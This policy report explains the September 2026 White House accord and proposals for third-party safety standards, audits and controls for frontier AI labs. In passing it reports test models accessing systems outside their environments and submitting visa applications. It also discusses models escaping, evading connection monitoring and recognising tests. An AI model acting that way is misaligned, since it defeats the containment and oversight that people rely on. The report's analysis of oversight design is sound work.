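# Third-party safety standards and shared technical controls for frontier AI companies

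## Standards, controls and audits, and what AI companies have promised

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The handful of companies that build such models each set their own safety rules and mostly check their own compliance. Under third-party safety standards, the same written requirements would apply to every company, and someone outside the company would check whether it meets them.

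In 2026 part of this became an official promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models under test had accessed computer systems outside the test environment. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House, promising among other things to bring in independent auditors. In December they accepted dates for doing so, but they have not yet accepted a common standard for those auditors to apply.

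### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the words in this field are older than AI, and a sandwich factory is enough to explain them.

A safety standard is a written set of requirements, the same for every company covered, against which people can judge compliance. For example, a country might require every sandwich factory to keep its chilled food at 5 °C or below and record the temperature every hour. Each factory probably also has a handbook, which its own managers wrote and can rewrite at any time, and which may be stricter or looser than the standard. The AI equivalent of the handbook is the company safety framework, one company's own published policy on the risks it tests for and what it does about them. Two factories can both follow their handbooks fully and still keep their food at different temperatures. Comparing AI companies by their frameworks has the same basic problem, because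 two companies can each follow their own framework and still take different precautions.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a thermostat, an alarm or a rule that somebody signs a log each hour. For a frontier model, the usual examples are isolation (cutting a test environment off from the internet), monitoring of what the model does, and a mechanism for stopping it. A well-designed control can still fail, as when a correctly wired alarm has a dead battery. Auditors therefore assess a control's design separately from its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it works in daily use. They can judge the alarm's design from a wiring diagram, but to judge its operating effectiveness they have to examine how it performed over a period of ordinary use.

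An evaluation tests the product. A food laboratory swabs a sandwich for bacteria, and an AI evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a server and whether it tries to when nobody asked. An audit checks the producer. A food auditor reads the temperature logs, checks the cold room with her own thermometer, and asks the night shift what they do when the alarm sounds. In AI, a third-party audit is an independent outsider's check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Neither can replace the other, because a clean swab is weak evidence about next week's sandwiches and a well-run cold room does not prove that a particular sandwich is safe.

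An audit may lead to certification, a formal statement that the factory met the standard, usually with an expiry date. How much a buyer should rely on that statement depends on the assurance level, which is how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves given its access, length and scope. A month with full access justifies more confidence than an afternoon's visit with two days' notice. The reliability of a certification also depends on the quality of the auditor. Accreditation is a higher body's formal finding that an auditor is competent and independent.

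Checks are classified by who does them. A factory manager who reads her own thermometer is doing a first-party check. A supermarket chain that sends its own inspector before signing a supply contract is doing a second-party check. The inspector does not work for the factory, but the supermarket has a stake in the result because it wants both safe food and a large order delivered on time. A third-party check comes from someone with no stake in the sale, although the factory commonly chooses and pays the third party.

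### The September accord

The six executives and President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX, the name used in later statements), and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

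Each company promised to set up what the text calls "four layers of controls and audits". The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces much of the text verbatim.

The bottom layer consists of internal controls. Companies are to monitor the capabilities and "alignment" of their models (roughly, whether a model pursues what its makers intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause that addresses the year's incidents fairly directly. A company could read "deployment" in the accord as including or excluding internal deployment, meaning the use of models in its own business, often before releasing them to the public or without ever releasing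 them.

An internal team is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that any problems are fixed. Each company is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), an independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both the internal and external checkers, and must ensure that the company remedies the problems they find.

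In the sandwich factory's terms, the accord provides for a thermostat, a manager with a thermometer, a visiting inspector, and directors who read the records from the other three. The internal team is a first-party check, and strictly speaking the board committee is too, even if its members hold no management job. Only the external auditor or evaluator is a third party.

The accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator to check whether a company's controls are running as they should, but this is an auditor's job. Auditing and evaluating are different skills, and an organisation with an excellent record of testing models may never have examined whether a company's night-time monitoring works. If a company hired an evaluator and got back a set of test scores, the contract would match the accord's wording, but the scores would not show whether the controls were working.

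The four layers also include no second-party check, so nothing in them lets one company, such as Google, look inside another, such as Meta. Each company polices itself and hires one outsider to help. Trump described the arrangement differently, telling reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Under the accord, a common standard could come only from the one thing the six companies promised to do together, which was to meet regularly and work out updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable.

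The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, called it "a statement of principles". The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. But the same day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

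People at or close to the meeting disagreed about how much the accord achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Outside experts also disagreed in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance innovation against regulation, and pointed out that companies also innovate in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith, given the hacking incidents and the greater consequences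 as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

Some of the doubt comes from experience. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of those commitments called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that they lacked detail on who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September in a second round, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described as a "bridge to government action". Five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord, all but xAI, had therefore made broadly similar promises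 three years before. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six. The 2026 accord is more specific about how companies will be checked, since it puts an auditor and a board committee in every company, but it adds little about who will do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to oversee the accord, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named its heads as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency for consumer protection and competition. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, is the chair, and the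 vice chairs are the trade commission's Andrew Ferguson, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar trouble. The Force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the Force's first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules.

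Even so, the Force's leaders issued a warning to AI companies in October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. They said that late notification, inadequate correction and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not name a penalty.

On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the Force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. Semafor, which broke the news, described "official deadlines for four central goals of its nonbinding accord" and judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published a statement later that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments in that statement. They fit the layers of the accord as follows.

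| Deadline | What each company is to do | Layer of the accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor or evaluator |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
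| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and assess whether the company is keeping to the accord | Board committee |

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording from a Reuters report. In that wording, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, and they "committed to having in place minimum internal standards", but they only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. For the controls themselves, the companies only have to announce a timeline by the end of December, and that timeline can be any length.

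The dates still have some value. Before 3 December, a company could say indefinitely that it was looking for an auditor. From 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative.

### What the dates leave open

The largest gap is the lack of a common standard to audit against. The auditor is supposed to determine whether controls are "operating as intended", which most naturally means as the company intended. Suppose one company's rule is to review every outgoing connection from a test environment within an hour, and another's is to review them once a week. If both companies follow their rules, both auditors will truthfully report that the controls operate as intended. But a model that escapes at the second company may go unnoticed for six days, and a customer who read both reports could not tell which company had the stricter rule.

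The "minimum internal standards" due on 31 January might close this gap if the six companies write them together, in the regular meetings they promised, because auditors could then test every company against the same minimums. If each company writes its own, there will be six separate sets. The White House's phrase allows for both, though "internal" suggests the second. Auditors might instead use an outside standard, perhaps from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported in September to be planning. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimums are due, so an auditor may well sign a contract without knowing what standard the audit will use.

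As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees aim to review compliance by 31 January. An auditor who starts on 31 December would have a month to examine the controls, and the minimum standards for those controls may come into force on the last day of that month. That might be enough time to assess the controls' design, but not to establish their operating effectiveness under the standards, because there would be no period of normal operation to examine. The first compliance reviews will probably rest on what the companies' own staff tell the directors.

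The accord is nearly as unclear about who will read the audit. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, but the accord provides only for the company's own board committee to read the findings. It does not promise to publish them, even in summary, or to send them to the Force. The reporting channel that Michael is building is for incidents, which a company learns of because something went wrong, whereas an audit is supposed to find faults before they cause harm.

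So far, there is no set penalty for a breach. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, in Mascellino's words, and the December commitments are also voluntary. Trump's theory of enforcement was that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He is partly right, since a company that lets a model loose on a hospital's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers, with or without the accord. But those consequences follow only if the model causes harm, and a careless company may be lucky. If nothing goes wrong that year, a company that hires no auditor, or ignores its auditor's findings, faces no penalty and saves money and time that its more careful rivals have spent.

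Companies have therefore promised much of the needed structure: controls, people inside to check them, someone from outside to check them again, and directors who receive the results. Whether it comes to deserve the public's confidence depends on what the standard requires, who does the audits, and what makes a company comply when its competitors might not. The accord doesn't specify any of these, and nobody can settle what the standard requires until someone has the job of writing it.

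## Deciding who writes the standard and whom it covers

Suppose a safety standard sets a time limit for reviewing the outgoing connections from a company's test environments. To choose well between an hour, a day and a week, the people writing the standard need to know how many connections a busy laboratory makes, how many of them software can clear without human review, and how much harm a model could do in the meantime. Most of the people who know these things work for the companies the limit would cover, and a company that already reviews its connections once a day will naturally think a day is about right.

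Whoever writes a standard needs technical knowledge and independence from the companies, and few people have both. The writers must also work quickly, because a limit that suited last year's models may be useless for this year's. People who had no part in the writing must also accept the result as legitimate.

### Four possible authors

An industry body would have the most knowledge and act the fastest. Engineers from three or four companies could compare their records, agree on a limit and put it into force within weeks. But they could also choose a limit that requires none of them to change what they do, and outsiders would have no good way to tell.

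A government institute has no product to sell. The natural American candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which counts testing, evaluation and the development of standards among its tasks, according to NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated in 2026). It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models with their makers' cooperation. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it draws on three years of testing such models but disclaims any wish to impose requirements, and hopes instead that the practices it helps to develop will later inform formal standards. (It names as a partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", almost certainly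 the American centre, renamed after Trump's order on terminology.)

A government body that writes the standard has two weaknesses. First, it can be independent of the companies and still depend on whoever won the last election. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control for roughly this reason. Second, it has limited access to the models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), by three current or former policy specialists, including a former chief AI adviser at NIST, describes how outside evaluators see a model only when its maker chooses to show it, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

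A rival proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government write the standard. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards required for each. They would have six months to publish. The laboratories and agencies know far more about weapons than any AI company, so they are well placed to judge which models are dangerous. But they may not know how a company should supervise thousands of AI agents working on its own code.

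Formal standards organisations are the most widely accepted choice to write a standard, but also the slowest. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), national standards bodies have one vote each, and a typical standard takes about three years. In 2023 the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within a company, but it mostly concerns management processes and would not settle whether a day is too long. The European Commission asked the regional organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) points out that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Amodei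 was criticising legislatures, but a standards committee that began drafting at the start of those four years and took three years would have published with only one year left.

A mixed body tries to use the companies' knowledge while reducing their control. Company engineers and outside experts write the standard together, and a government agency usually has to approve it. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for overseeing the people who audit AI companies, in which a private non-profit that can keep pace with the industry sets standards and the government gives them final approval.

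In theory, the mixed body looks best of the four, since each of the others badly fails at least one test. But it needs a government willing to take part.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a mixed body of this kind on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would have federal oversight, funding mostly from the industry, and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run. It would write tests for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception, and would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on the tests that bear on national security.

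At first, companies would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The companies would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually build its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

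The government seemed interested at first. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA and developed with Bessent's involvement, according to specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were holding their own talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that these began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

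Late in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without the planned federal oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they did so because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

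Under the White House's October plan for the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton may permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows the self-regulatory model well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Americans do not need permission to found a private standards body, so his permission would matter mainly if it brought other benefits, such as official recognition, a federal reviewer for the rules, or some reassurance about competition law.

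Comparing the Standards Authority to FINRA is rather generous. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA by law, and FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval. The three AI companies have copied FINRA's industry funding and technical committees, but so far membership is voluntary and no public agency can reject a weak rule.

### The argument over self-regulation

The case for the Standards Authority rests largely on timing. The auditors due by 31 December still have no common standard to apply. Three companies that already run the relevant systems could write one sooner than anybody else. Even a lenient standard would help a little, because a customer could compare two companies on the same requirement. Some commentators also prefer self-regulation on principle. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian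 Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways and saw it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

Bill Gates disagreed, saying in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, as Stan reports. A defender of the Standards Authority can agree that self-regulation is not enough and still want the body as a stopgap. The companies asked for federal oversight before they gave up on it, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

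The Standards Authority is a stopgap, but it could last. If it appears to work, Congress will feel less pressure to act, and companies that asked for a law during a difficult period may no longer want one once conditions improve. It is hard to say how large this effect would be. The founders could reduce it by requiring in the charter that the body submit its rules to a federal agency as soon as one has the power to approve them.

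Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who drafts them, who gets to take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting", as The Straits Times quotes him. Hassabis's proposal partly answers this objection because it would exempt every model below the frontier, so a smaller company might have no new duties. However, the largest companies would have a strong say in where the frontier begins, and customers might come to expect a certificate even from exempt companies.

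The big companies do not agree among themselves either. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Musk has called for leading companies, including three or four Chinese ones, to test each other's models before release. This second-party check would need no new institution, but each rival could apply its own idea of what is safe. The three companies planning the Standards Authority are only half of the accord's signatories.

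Even a well-written standard may change little if nobody has to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults in a model but cannot by themselves change how a company behaves. Among other things, she wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults testers find. Companies with a vote on the rules might well prefer to leave that duty out.

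### How companies capture a standards body

Companies capture a standards body when they gain enough control over it that its rules serve them rather than the public. They can usually do this through votes, funding and staff time, without bribery or even bad faith.

If a board has five members from companies and six from outside, and decides by simple majority, the outsiders can impose the one-hour limit over the companies' objections only if all six agree. If one of them has a research grant from a company, or hopes for a job at one, the companies have a majority in practice. FINRA's public governors have to outnumber its industry governors, but Council on Foreign Relations specialists report that people still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually shift the board.

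Requiring a two-thirds majority would make things worse, because the limit would then need eight of the eleven votes and any four of the five company members could block it. A better arrangement would give outsiders several more seats than the companies, let a simple majority tighten a rule, and require a majority of the outsiders to agree to loosen one.

Funding is a harder question. Hassabis argued that it must be substantial and come mostly from industry, because the body would have to hire excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists see a parallel with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The specialists would therefore have companies pay for shared testing equipment, but use only non-industry money to write the specifications,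 which define "safe" and "tested". This seems right, and it also seems affordable, since most of the expense Hassabis had in mind is for testing, and a few dozen people who write requirements cost very little by this industry's standards.

The least visible route is through the drafting itself. A company can send ten salaried engineers to every meeting, while a consumer group sends one volunteer to some of them, and whoever brings a finished text to the table has an advantage over people who merely object to it. The open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, whose signatories include Oxfam, Transparency International and Public Citizen, deals with this sort of influence. The signatories had standards on subjects such as climate and human rights in mind, but most of their rules carry over to AI:

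- The body publishes who funds it, how much they give and on what conditions.
- Companies have no part in choosing the members who represent everyone else.
- The body shows how it dealt with outside comments at each stage, and gives its reasons when it rejects one.
- Members declare their interests in a public register and observe a cooling-off period when they move between the body and the industry.

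Published comments would help most with a requirement like the time limit. If a company asked to extend it from an hour to a day, anyone could see which company asked, its reason, and why the drafters agreed. Some comments would reveal security weaknesses, but the body could withhold those details and still publish the company's name and request. Consultation without such a record is much weaker. The Super Intelligence Force plans to reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but people can speak at a meeting without affecting the outcome.

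Because the field moves quickly, a strict cooling-off period excludes former employees while their knowledge is most useful. An engineer who left a frontier company last month knows how its monitoring works now, but much of that knowledge will be stale in two years. Such an engineer could tell a board that the one-hour limit the companies call impossible can be met. One compromise is to let recent employees advise the drafters but not vote.

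### Four ways to draw the line

Whoever writes the standard will probably decide whom it covers. In Hassabis's plan, the standards body chooses the benchmarks and thresholds that make a model "Frontier-class". A company with influence over the body could therefore weaken a requirement and also move the threshold to cover a rival or exempt itself. This is a good reason to set the coverage rule early and publicly. The criteria usually proposed are training compute, revenue, measured capability and distance from the leading model.

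Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, and an outsider can check it roughly against records of chips and electricity. But compute is a fairly crude guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it.

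Revenue is even easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms that could not afford an audit. California uses revenue as a second test and places heavier duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. But such a threshold can miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and builds a very capable model without selling anything.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what people worry about. But someone has to test a model before knowing whether the standard applies to it, and a company that wants to avoid the standard can arrange to score just below the threshold. Tests also become less useful as models learn to score highly on them, and Hassabis would revise them perhaps every quarter. He expected companies to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige. They might while its duties are voluntary, but some would presumably give up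 the prestige to avoid a compulsory review.

The remaining option is to define the frontier by distance from the leader. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This keeps the group small, and the rule never needs updating. However, a model can still be dangerous when another company has a more capable one. Suppose the leading company has a model in January 2027 that can help a beginner shut down a hospital's computers, and a slower company has one in March 2028. A one-year rule would exclude the slower company because it is 14 months behind, even though its model could do the same harm. For the most serious dangers, then, a fixed capability threshold is safer than a moving one, even though it will cover more companies each year.

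### Three companies and two triggers

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger for coverage matters. Alder is a very large company with a popular chatbot. Birch is a small company with clever training methods. Cedar sells an old, modest model and lets only its own engineers use its best one. One possible trigger covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The other covers any company that offers the public a model scoring 80 or more on an agreed set of tests.

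| Company | Largest training run | Best model on sale | Best model in house | Compute trigger | Capability trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 4 × 10²⁶ operations | 91 | 93 | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 84 | 84 | Escapes | Covered |
| Cedar | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 70 | 95 | Covered | Escapes |

The compute trigger does not cover Birch, which used less than a third of the operations needed to set it off, although its product is well above the capability line. Cedar has the most capable model of the three, but it falls outside the capability trigger because the public cannot buy the model.

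A rule that covers any company meeting either trigger would catch all three. It would also catch a company that spent 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a mediocre model, which seems acceptable if that company can earn lighter duties by letting an outsider test everything it has. The compute count is also useful as an early warning, because a body that knows about Cedar's enormous training run has a reason to ask what it produced.

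### Models that never go on sale

Cedar escapes coverage because of the word "offers". Hassabis's review has a similar gap. It takes place up to 30 days before release, but a company might use a model internally for months before then, or never release it. Brundage and colleagues would include internal deployment in audits, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. The AI Security Institute also sees risks emerging earlier, during development. The incidents that led to the September accord involved models under test, so a standard that applied only from release would not have covered them.

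The objection is that a model's internal use has no clear starting point. Developers test a model constantly while they train it, and requiring a full review before every test would stop the research. The standard could instead name events that a company can hardly miss: the first time the model gets access to the internet or to the company's main code, or the first time employees outside the development team can give it tasks. Different requirements could then begin at different events. Isolation and monitoring would apply from the earliest tests, when they are most needed, and a fuller review would come before wide use inside the company.

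### Developers who did not sign

The accord covers only its six signatories, which Duball lists in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It does not cover Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere or any Chinese developer. Whether a company is covered has little to do with how much danger it poses, because signing is voluntary and the companies with the weakest precautions have the most reason not to sign.

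Hassabis would apply his framework to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. That could work once the law required models to pass the tests before entering the American market, but a voluntary body could not keep them out. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations also doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would readily accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Foreign companies could ignore such a body even more easily.

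A voluntary body could still do two things about companies that have not signed its standard. It could publish the standard free of charge, so that those companies could adopt it anyway and customers could ask why if they did not. It could also test their models and report the scores beside those of its members, using models on sale as far as the terms of use allow and downloading any that the developers have published. These tests would give the public some idea of what the models can do, but they would not replace an audit. For example, the body could not find out how quickly a company reviews the connections from its test environments unless the company agreed to show it.

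## Turning safety aims into requirements that can be checked

Once a body has been assigned to write the standard and knows which companies it covers, someone has to draft the requirements. Suppose an early draft requires companies to review outgoing connections from their test environments "promptly", and two auditors visit a company whose staff usually take five hours. One auditor used to work in bank security, where five hours is very slow, and fails the company. The other has seen companies that never review them, and passes it. The draft allows both verdicts because "promptly" leaves each auditor to decide how long is too long.

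A requirement is checkable if two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The September accord does not pass this test, as would be expected of a one-page text.

### The parts of a requirement

A complete rule about outgoing connections has seven parts. Its aim is to catch a model that is reaching outside computers before it does damage there. The required action is a review of each connection by a person, or by software that alerts one. The trigger, which starts the duty, is the opening of a connection from any environment where someone is testing a model. The measure is whether the review happens within one hour of the connection opening.

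The company also has to keep evidence, in this case a log that records both times automatically and that the testing team cannot edit. The auditor tests the requirement by drawing 200 connections at random and checking how long each review took. She should draw them from the network equipment's records, because the company's review log will omit any connection that nobody noticed. Finally, the requirement might exempt connections to a short list of approved addresses, which the company has to write down before the test begins.

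The event that starts a deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. If a one-hour deadline starts when an employee "becomes aware" of a connection, a company can avoid missing it by not looking for connections.

### Prescribed measures, required outcomes and safety cases

The one-hour rule is a prescribed measure, a specific step that the standard requires the company to take. A standard could pursue the same aim by requiring an outcome, such as detecting at least 19 of 20 escapes that the auditor stages, and let the company choose the method. Or it could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would argue that no model under test could do serious harm outside its environment, and a reviewer would accept or reject the argument.

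Prescribed measures are the easiest to check, and they tell a new company exactly what to do. They also become outdated the fastest. A rule about network connections doesn't stop a model from escaping by persuading an employee to copy a file. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records that early versions specified how much computing power testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities and how large a safety margin to leave. Anthropic removed those figures in 2024 because specific methods could go out of date as research advanced. It has since stopped listing the controls that future models will need because it found such lists "overly rigid".

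A requirement based on outcomes still works when a company changes its method, because the auditor can stage the same escapes however the company tries to catch them. But passing a small test is limited evidence, since a company that misses one escape in seven on average would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Auditors cannot stage the worst harms, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. For these, a standard has to rely on a substitute, such as a set of laboratory questions, which may measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an association of leading AI companies, gives the example of a biology test that reflects general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to make a weapon.

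Safety cases suit risks for which no one has a proven method. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a close equivalent in AI. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The report divides some of these into smaller claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. For instance, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore challenge a particular point in the argument.

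Reaching a verdict is difficult because two honest reviewers could disagree about what is safe enough when the report rates one danger "very unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely". The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers commonly find, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. It also accepts that verdicts vary with the reviewer's expertise, and that the documents describe how designers intended a system to run, which may not be how it does run. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

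A standard can combine prescribed measures, required outcomes and safety cases. Prescribed measures work well for things that change slowly, such as keeping logs and testing on schedule. Required outcomes work for controls that an auditor can test directly. Safety cases can cover catastrophic risks, provided that someone outside the company has the authority to reject them, since otherwise the company is only explaining its decision.

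### What the company frameworks demand

The companies' own frameworks mix these styles in different proportions. Chemical and biological weapons are the best risk for comparing them, because every signatory to the accord except the chipmaker Nvidia has published a threshold for that risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Meta starts from a list of catastrophic scenarios and asks how far a model would help someone carry them out. xAI sets a limit on how often its product answers forbidden questions. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives each version's date. Where a framework has a separate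 threshold for more advanced weapons, the table shows the lower one.

| Framework | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as the present ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before deployment |
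| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal review of a safety case before general release |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model gives significant help towards a listed scenario ("high"), or would uniquely enable it ("critical") | No release if high; development stops if critical |
| xAI, August 2025 | The product answers at least 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions | No deployment until the rate falls |

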